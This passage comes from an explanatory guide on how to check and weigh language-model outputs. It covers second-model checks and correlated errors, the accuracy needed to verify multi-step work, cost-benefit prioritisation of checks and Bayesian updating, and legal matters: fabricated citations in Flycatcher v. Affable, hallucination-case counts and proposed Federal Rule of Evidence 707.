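Luna had searched only PayPal's own site, included Chriss's name in the search, and opened none of the 18 results. Searching for "PayPal chief executive" without a name is a better test, because it doesn't favour pages that mention the expected answer. A recent page from another organisation also helps. Two websites that copied the same press release count as one source. Even an independent search can't reveal an error that every page repeats.

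This check takes about as much work as looking the fact up without a model, so it makes sense for the few facts that matter most. If the user finds a good page, they can paste it into the prompt and ask again. In one of Walters and colleagues' tests, an open Google model endorsed 14 of 50 outdated claims about sport when it had to find the right page among the search results, and none when the page was in the prompt. A much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, still endorsed 8 of 49 with the page in its prompt, so pasting in the page does not always work for weak models.

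### Asking a second model

A second model can catch mistakes that only the first one makes, and asking it takes less than a minute. But different models often make the same mistake.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. The rate was higher for models from the same company, and for more accurate models, even ones from different companies. A user who picks the two best models may therefore get a less independent second opinion than expected.

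Newer models also often pick the same wrong answers. Manrique and colleagues gave 15 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 305 multiple-choice questions on Colombian law. They report that models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. In two of three comparisons in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), GPT and Claude models picked the same wrong answers to difficult science questions more often than expected by chance.

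To see how shared errors affect the value of a second model's answer, suppose two models each get 80% of a set of four-option questions right. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 4% of the questions and pick the same wrong option on about 1.3%. Both would be right on 64%, so about 98% of the answers they agreed on would be right.

Now suppose that the two models tend to get the same questions wrong. Both are wrong on 12% of the questions, and in 60% of those cases they pick the same wrong option. They then agree on the right answer for 72% of the questions and on a wrong one for 7.2%, so agreement raises the chance that the first model is right from 80% to only 91%. Disagreement is more informative, because it lowers that chance to about 38%. The models disagree on 20.8% of the questions, which includes the 8% where only the first model is right.

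Adding more models doesn't solve the problem. In the Colombian test, the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while Gemini 3.1 Pro alone was right 90.5% of the time. The vote still beat 11 of the 15 models, whose average score was about 75%, so a user who doesn't know which model is best would do better with the vote than with a model picked at random. Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that voting doesn't help is therefore too strong. But if 15 models with that average score had made independent errors, the vote would have been right about 98% of the time.

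Shared errors, like the biases described earlier, affect models that mark other models' work. If the marker would give the same wrong answer, it will mark that answer as right. Kim and colleagues found that this inflated the scores of models less accurate than the marker, especially those from the same company as the marker.

A second model is more useful for checking an answer when it has sources to read. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) reports that search results generally helped models detect and correct false statements more than extra reasoning did, though the benefit depended on the results' quality. Fan and colleagues used a model to read the cited sources and judge whether they supported each claim. It agreed with the two students' joint verdicts 87.9% of the time, while the students agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. Someone with a hundred citations could have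 a second model compare each one with its source, then check the doubtful ones and a sample of the rest themselves.

### Asking an expert

An expert can notice errors that none of the other checks look for, such as a missing exception, a law from the wrong country or a question that doesn't fit the client's problem. Non-experts can easily miss these because a wrong answer may still address the question directly. On Manrique and colleagues' written legal questions, the models whose answers kept most closely to the question tended to be less correct. About half of the laws and rulings the models cited were either the wrong ones or didn't exist.

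Experts also miss errors. In that study, a legal assistant, a specialist and a committee reviewed the questions and edited 93% of them at least once. One approved question still had an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)". An expert who reads an answer for its legal reasoning may not check every figure in it.

Asking an expert costs more than any other check, and if a lawyer has to repeat all the research, the model has saved her little work. It's cheaper to do the other checks first and then ask her a narrow question, such as whether a particular exception applies, with the relevant text attached.

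### When checked results can be reused

In a long task, checking each intermediate result lets the user keep the ones that pass and redo only the step that failed. But any check sometimes misses a wrong result, and later steps then build on it.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, work out how accurate the check has to be. In their procedure, a model produces a result for one step and a check accepts or rejects it. The first accepted result becomes the starting point for the next step. After a rejection the model tries again, up to a fixed number of times. If $\alpha$ is the share of accepted results that are wrong, and the model never runs out of attempts, all $N$ steps are right with a probability of $(1-\alpha)^N$. To keep the probability of failure below $d$, the share has to satisfy

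$$\alpha < 1-(1-d)^{1/N}.$$

To keep the chance of failure over 100 steps to 5%, no more than about 0.05% of accepted results can be wrong, or one in roughly 1,950. For the million moves of the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, the limit would be about one in 20 million.

Most everyday checks are much weaker than that. Suppose a model gets each step right 90% of the time, and the check accepts 95% of right steps and 10% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 steps, it accepts 855 right ones and 10 wrong ones, so about 1.2% of the accepted steps are wrong. The chance that 100 accepted steps are all right is only about 31%. To raise that chance to 95%, the check would have to accept fewer than about one in 230 wrong steps instead of one in ten.

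Allowing more attempts doesn't reduce the share of accepted results that are wrong. Each attempt goes through the same check, so 1.2% of the results accepted on the second or tenth attempt are also wrong. Extra attempts only make it more likely that one of the results passes.

With an accurate check, getting a long task right needn't take many attempts. In an example by Liu and colleagues, a task has 100 steps, and the model gets up to 12 attempts at each. The check rejects half of all results, and only 0.02% of those it accepts are wrong. The model then gets all 100 steps right more than 95% of the time, after fewer than 200 attempts on average. But a stricter check may take more work to run, and if it also rejects more of the right results, the model needs more attempts. When the model usually gets the whole task right anyway, checking every step may take more work than starting again after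 an occasional failure.

The limit applies to the worst case, in which no later step corrects an earlier error, so a process that does correct earlier errors could tolerate a weaker check. The analysis also assumes that every attempt at a step has the same chance of success. Telling the model why its last attempt failed may raise that chance, but the guarantee then no longer applies. Liu and colleagues' experiments don't test the guarantee itself.

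Any reasoning the user keeps along with a result has to be right too. If someone checks that a subtotal is 4,180 but leaves the model's working in the conversation, that working may still contain a wrong assumption. It is safer to start a new conversation with only the checked result and the conditions it depends on, such as whether the subtotal includes tax.

### Choosing what to check first

Few people can check everything. If $p$ is the chance that an item is wrong, $s$ the share of errors that a check would catch, $L$ the cost of an uncaught error and $c$ the cost of the check, then checking is worthwhile when

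$$p \times s \times L > c.$$

(This assumes that an error costs little to fix once someone has found it.)

Suppose a small firm has used a model to draft a bid for a public contract and values its time at €1 a minute. All the figures in the table are invented.

| Item | Chance it is wrong | Cost of an error | Check | Errors caught | Cost of check | Expected saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submission deadline | 3% | €20,000 | Open the cited page | 90% | €2 | €540 |
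| Total price | 5% | €10,000 | Use a spreadsheet | 99% | €3 | €495 |
| Meaning of a liability clause | 20% | €15,000 | Ask a lawyer | 90% | €400 | €2,700 |
| Market statistic in the introduction | 30% | €20 | Search independently | 80% | €20 | €4.80 |

If time or money is short, the firm should check the items in order of savings per euro spent: the deadline (€270), the total price (€165), then the liability clause (just under €7). The statistic is the item most likely to be wrong, but it isn't worth checking, because the check would cost €20 and save only €16 on average even if the statistic were certain to be wrong. The firm could leave it out instead.

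For €2, the firm could also ask a second model about the liability clause. If this caught 30% of the errors, it would save €900 on average, much more per euro spent than the lawyer. But there would still be a 14% chance of an undetected error. The lawyer would then save another €1,890 on average for her €400 fee, so the firm should consult her even if the two models agree.

The chances of error are the hardest figures to estimate. The firm can start with published error rates for similar questions, as long as the models tested worked in the same way, and replace them with its own rates once it has checked a few dozen answers. Rough estimates are often good enough. Even with a one in 1,000 chance of error, the deadline would still be worth checking, because the check would save €18 on average and cost €2.

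The three worthwhile checks cost €405 in total. A firm that wrote the bid itself would probably need the lawyer too, so only the other €5 should be weighed against the time the model saved.

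## How much weight an output deserves as evidence

Some answers go unchecked because checking them isn't worth the effort, and others pass a weak check. In both cases the user has to treat the answer as one piece of evidence among others. Probability theory gives an exact rule for combining it with what the user already knows.

### The updating rule

The rule is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 50% corresponds to odds of 1, and 75% to odds of 3. The prior odds are the ones the user would give before seeing the model's answer, and the posterior odds are the ones afterwards. They are related by

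$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \frac{P(\text{output} \mid \text{claim true})}{P(\text{output} \mid \text{claim false})}.$$

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the output is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose a model answers "yes" to 95% of true claims of a certain kind and 30% of false ones. The likelihood ratio of a "yes" is 0.95/0.30, or about 3.2. If the user thought the claim had a 50% chance of being true, a "yes" raises the odds from 1:1 to about 3.2:1, which is a probability of 76%. Out of 1,000 such claims, half of them true, the model answers "yes" to 475 of the true ones and 150 of the false ones, so 475 of its 625 "yes" answers, or 76%, are correct.

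A "no" from this model is much stronger evidence than a "yes". The model answers "no" to 5% of true claims and 70% of false ones, so the likelihood ratio is 1/14, and a "no" lowers the probability that a claim is true from 50% to 7%.

| Probability before asking | After a "yes" | After a "no" |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26% | 0.8% |
| 50% | 76% | 7% |
| 90% | 97% | 39% |

A surprising claim is still probably false after this model affirms it. Someone who remembers only that the model affirms 95% of true claims might think the claim is 95% likely to be true.

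To estimate the two percentages, a user could take 40 statements from old work known to be true, change half of them to make them false, and ask the model about each one. The test needs false statements because true ones alone would give the 95% but not the 30%. The result will be rough. If the model affirms 6 of the 20 false statements, its long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 54%, which would put the 76% anywhere from 64% to 89%.

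An open question often gives stronger evidence than one that suggests the answer. Suppose a user thinks a bridge opened in 1931, with a 50% chance of being right. If she asks "Did it open in 1931?", a model that tends to agree may answer yes whether or not she is right. If she asks when it opened, the model might answer 1931 60% of the time if that is the right year, but only 2% of the time if it isn't, because there are many other possible years. The likelihood ratio would be 30, and an answer of 1931 would raise the probability to 97%. This doesn't work if her guess came from a web page that the model was also trained on, because the model would then be likely to answer 1931 even if the page was wrong.

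### Why three answers are not three witnesses

If the user asks the yes-or-no question three times and gets "yes" each time, multiplying by 3.2 three times is correct only if the answers are independent once the truth is fixed. This means that a model that has wrongly affirmed a false claim once is no more likely than before to affirm it again. In that case, the odds would be about 32 to 1, or a probability of 97%.

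Suppose instead that the model says "yes" to 20% of false claims every time it is asked, perhaps because they sound right, and to each of the others one time in eight. Its overall rate for false claims is still 30%. Suppose also that it says "yes" to 90% of true claims every time and to each of the rest half the time, which makes 95% overall. The first "yes" multiplies the odds by 3.2, as before, but the second multiplies them by only 1.4 and the third by 1.04. Three answers therefore raise the probability to 82% instead of 97%. Asking again would leave it at about 82%, because repeating the question can't expose errors the model makes every time.

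The rule still works with several answers, as long as each new likelihood ratio accounts for the earlier answers. For a second model, this means estimating how often it answers "yes" to false claims that the first model has already affirmed. This will usually be higher than its rate for false claims in general, because models often share errors.

### Outputs that would have appeared anyway

If an output is equally likely whether a claim is true or false, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the output is no evidence. This happens when the request determines the answer. Scarinci Hollenbeck's *How Expert Witness AI Use Ends Up In Discovery* (2026) describes a lawsuit over a 2020 explosion in Houston. 3M hired an engineer as an expert witness, and he used ChatGPT to prepare his report. About 350 pages of his ChatGPT history came to light during his deposition (questioning under oath before the trial),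 including a request to "show how 3M is 0% at fault". The jury later put 30% of the fault on 3M, but ChatGPT could have produced an argument for 0% whatever 3M had done.

The same goes for asking a model to support a conclusion in an essay or a business plan. The argument may contain facts worth checking, but the fact that a model can write one doesn't make the conclusion more likely to be true.

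### Fourteen cases that did not exist

In *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*, a trademark case in New York, the lawyer Steven Feldman filed a brief for Affable that cited 60 cases, 14 of which didn't exist. A lawyer for another defendant noticed and asked him to withdraw the brief, but he didn't. When Judge Katherine Polk Failla ordered him to explain himself, his reply contained a quotation that he attributed to an earlier court decision but came from a law firm's website. He then filed another brief citing one more case that didn't exist.

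By his own account, Feldman had put the first brief through three rounds of review by AI programs, and he admitted that he hadn't fully checked the citations himself. (He also claimed that the automated checks had introduced the errors, which the judge didn't believe.)

Hypothetical pass rates show how little such a review might achieve. Of the 60 citations, 46 were real, or 77%. Suppose an AI reviewer passes 95% of real citations and 80% of invented ones. About 80% of those it passes will be real, barely more than the original 77%. Now suppose someone looks up each citation in a legal database that finds 99% of real cases and wrongly seems to find 1% of invented ones. Then 99.7% of those that pass will be real. But looking up a citation doesn't check its quotations. The lawyer who spotted the errors also reported eight real cases that didn't contain the words Feldman had quoted from them,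 and someone would have to read the cases to catch those errors.

In February 2026 Judge Failla entered a default judgment against Affable, so it lost without a ruling on its arguments. She objected that Affable's lawyer, Feldman, had repeatedly filed false citations because he refused to verify them. She did not object to lawyers using AI to help with research and drafting. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026) suggests that Affable's remedy would now presumably be to sue Feldman for malpractice.

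The penalty was unusually harsh and followed several warnings and what the judge considered evasive and untrue answers. The New York State Bar Association article *Beyond the Mirage* compares it with another New York case, LeTennier, where the court ordered a lawyer to pay \$5,000 for similar false citations.

### Why a growing count is not an error rate

In *AI Hallucination Cases*, Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, lists decisions from around the world in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by an AI system. He also includes some cases in which nobody confirmed that AI was used. The list had 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026. Vaquill's company blog (2026) gives 2,184 on 10 October, 1,492 of them in the United States.

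The total grew by half in under five months, but it includes every case found since 2023, so it can hardly fall. *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (Keckley, 2026) reports that, over much of the same period, new cases were becoming less frequent. A legal scholar found that their number fell worldwide in both the second and third quarters of 2026. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* instead describes the problem as accelerating, because the database had 574 American cases for the first half of 2026, compared with 526 for all of 2025. Both accounts can be right if most of the rise came before the spring.

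To get an error rate from the number of new cases per quarter, we would have to divide it by the number of court filings that people prepared with AI, which nobody knows. That number has probably risen a great deal. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Suppose the number of filings prepared with AI went from 100,000 to 300,000 while the share containing an invented case fell from 1% to 0.5%. The number of filings with an invented case would rise from 1,000 to 1,500, although each filing had become half as likely to contain one.

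The database also leaves out errors that nobody noticed and those that a lawyer corrected before a court wrote about them. If judges and opposing lawyers check citations more often, the count will rise even if the filings haven't changed. Its cases still show what kinds of error reach the courts. Legal Reader reports that the firm LawDistrict analysed 3,609 errors, of which 53% were invented citations, 26% misdescribed a real case and 20% were false quotations. Checking only whether the case existed would have missed nearly half of these errors.

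Researchers can measure how often a model invents references by generating the text themselves and checking every reference. In 2023, William Walters and Esther Wilder had ChatGPT write 84 short academic literature reviews on 42 topics and looked up all 636 references. GPT-3.5 had invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 had invented 18%. Among the real references, 43% of GPT-3.5's and 24% of GPT-4's contained a substantive error, such as a wrong date or volume. Both models are long out of date, so these figures don't describe current ones, but the method would work for any model. It measures the rate in a model's output, while the rate in published articles also depends on how many authors look up their references before submitting.

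### Proposed Rule 707

American federal courts have been considering when to let a jury hear an AI system's conclusions. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires an expert witness to use reliable methods, including any AI tool the expert relied on, but it doesn't clearly apply when someone presents the output without an expert. In a summary reprinted in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin writes that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant did it.

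Proposed Rule 707 would close this gap. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, sets out the latest draft. Anyone who wanted to present AI output without an expert, where a human giving the same opinion would have to meet Rule 702, would need to show that the output

- will help the jury or judge decide the case,
- is based on sufficient facts or data,
- comes from reliable principles and methods, and
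- applies them reliably to the facts of the case.

The party offering the output would ordinarily have to have an expert explain how the system reliably produced it. In exceptional circumstances the court could accept other proof, and the committee's explanatory note mentions convincing validation tests and studies showing a low error rate. The other side would also be entitled to reasonable notice.

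Some critics consider the proposed rule unnecessary. According to Lexvisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026), the American Bar Association argued that the existing rules on expert testimony already cover sophisticated computer analysis. They do when an expert testifies, but the proposal concerns cases where none does. Other critics told the committee that there was no problem to solve yet. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties are already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases.

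The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) supported the aim but argued that the original text would encourage people to bring unreliable evidence to trial. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports that the law professor Andrea Roth answered a similar concern by pointing out that courts can already admit AI evidence without an expert. The later draft also partly meets the objection because it normally requires an expert.

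The definition has been harder to settle. Most commenters thought the original term, "machine-generated" evidence, covered too much. The new draft refers to artificial intelligence, defined as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans. That could arguably include much ordinary software. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that experts at a committee meeting on 15 October still had difficulty distinguishing AI from ordinary software.

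Bellin would instead extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI. Witnesses generally can't repeat what another person told them, but there are many exceptions for statements that courts consider trustworthy. He thinks these exceptions would work well for deciding which AI output to admit. The committee thinks the hearsay rule probably doesn't fit, because the remedy for hearsay is to cross-examine the person who made the statement, and nobody can cross-examine a program.

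Rule 707 is not in force and may never be. In May 2026 the committee decided not to release the new draft for public comment yet, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are moving towards shelving the judiciary's work on AI rules.

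The draft note advises judges to consider whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar to the case, whether people independent of the developer have evaluated it, and whether someone can reproduce its output. These are also good questions to ask outside a courtroom before accepting any claim about a model's accuracy.

### How people treat wrong advice

The same note suggests that judges should warn jurors that machine-generated evidence can be wrong. Experiments on people who receive AI advice support giving such a warning, but also give reason to doubt that it is enough.

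In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced group chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced group, the figures were 82% and 46%. The study didn't involve a language model, and it compared wrong advice with right advice, which makes the harm look larger than a comparison with no advice would. But even radiologists with long experience often accepted a wrong suggestion about an image they could examine themselves.

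Warnings help if they appear with the answers that are likely to be wrong. In 2024, Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine expressed uncertainty in the first person, as in "I'm not sure, but...", people agreed with it less and got more questions right. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but..." had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance. With either wording, people still accepted some wrong answers. A standing notice that AI can make mistakes is less informative because it appears under every answer. It might make users more careful in general, but it can't help them decide which answers to check.

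In the experiments that Müller and colleagues reviewed, explanations helped when they made an answer easier to check. Changing when people see the advice can also help. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Buçinca and colleagues tested several designs that made people think first, for example by having them decide before they saw the AI's suggestion. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions with these designs than when the suggestions came with an explanation, but they tended to like the designs less.

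Anyone can do this without special software by writing down an answer and a rough probability before asking the model. The updating rule also requires this probability as its prior. It is hard to estimate honestly after reading a fluent answer.

### When reliance is justified

Other sources make mistakes too, so it would be unfair to expect a model to make none. In 2005, the journal *Nature* had experts review 42 pairs of articles on scientific subjects from Wikipedia and *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. They found about four inaccuracies per article in Wikipedia and three in Britannica, though Britannica disputed the method. The postgraduate students who checked citations for Fan and colleagues disagreed with each other on 7.5% of the claims. A model that is wrong 3% of the time may be a better source than the person who would otherwise do the work.

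People can also make mistakes by rejecting a model's good advice. In a randomized trial that Goh and colleagues published in 2024, 50 doctors worked through written descriptions of patients. All had their usual resources, and half also had GPT-4. The median scores were 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 on its own, with prompts written by the researchers, scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors who had GPT-4 may have written worse prompts than the researchers, or given too little weight to good answers. Written cases leave out much of what makes diagnosis difficult, so the trial doesn't show that GPT-4 could replace a doctor. But doctors who followed its suggestions more often would probably have scored higher on these cases.

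Some people also have no better alternative. LawDistrict found that 60% of the American court cases with AI errors involved people representing themselves, and Hicks points out that such people often can't get a lawyer. Free tools for looking up whether a case exists and what it says would help them, whereas telling them to rely on a professional does not.

Relying on a model's answers without checking each one can be reasonable, but it requires a record of the model's performance on the task in question. How good that record must be depends on how much harm an error does. For example, if a firm uses a model to copy delivery dates from emails into a calendar, checking a date might cost €2 and catch any error, while a wrong date costs €50. Checking every date is worthwhile only if more than 4% are wrong. If the firm checks 74 dates chosen at random and all are right, it can be 95% confident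 that the error rate is below 4%. Two errors in 200 would also be good enough, since that makes a rate above about 3% unlikely.

If a wrong date cost €2,000, the error rate would have to be below 0.1%. To establish that, the firm would have to check nearly 3,000 dates and find no errors, so for most firms it would be simpler to keep checking every date.

The firm has to check each date against the email itself. Like a calibration table, the record applies only to the same kind of task, done by the same version of the model with the same tools. A record from short emails in English is little evidence of how well the model handles long ones in Polish.

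Once the firm has a good enough record, it can rely on the dates and check a random sample of, say, 20 a week. If the error rate stays at 1%, the firm will find an error about one week in five. If the rate rises to 10%, the firm will find at least one error nearly nine weeks in ten, so errors several weeks in a row are a good reason to go back to checking everything. Spot checks are much worse at finding rare errors. If one date in 1,000 is wrong, a weekly sample of 20 has only a 2% chance of including one, so the firm should still check every date on which a missed delivery would be very expensive.
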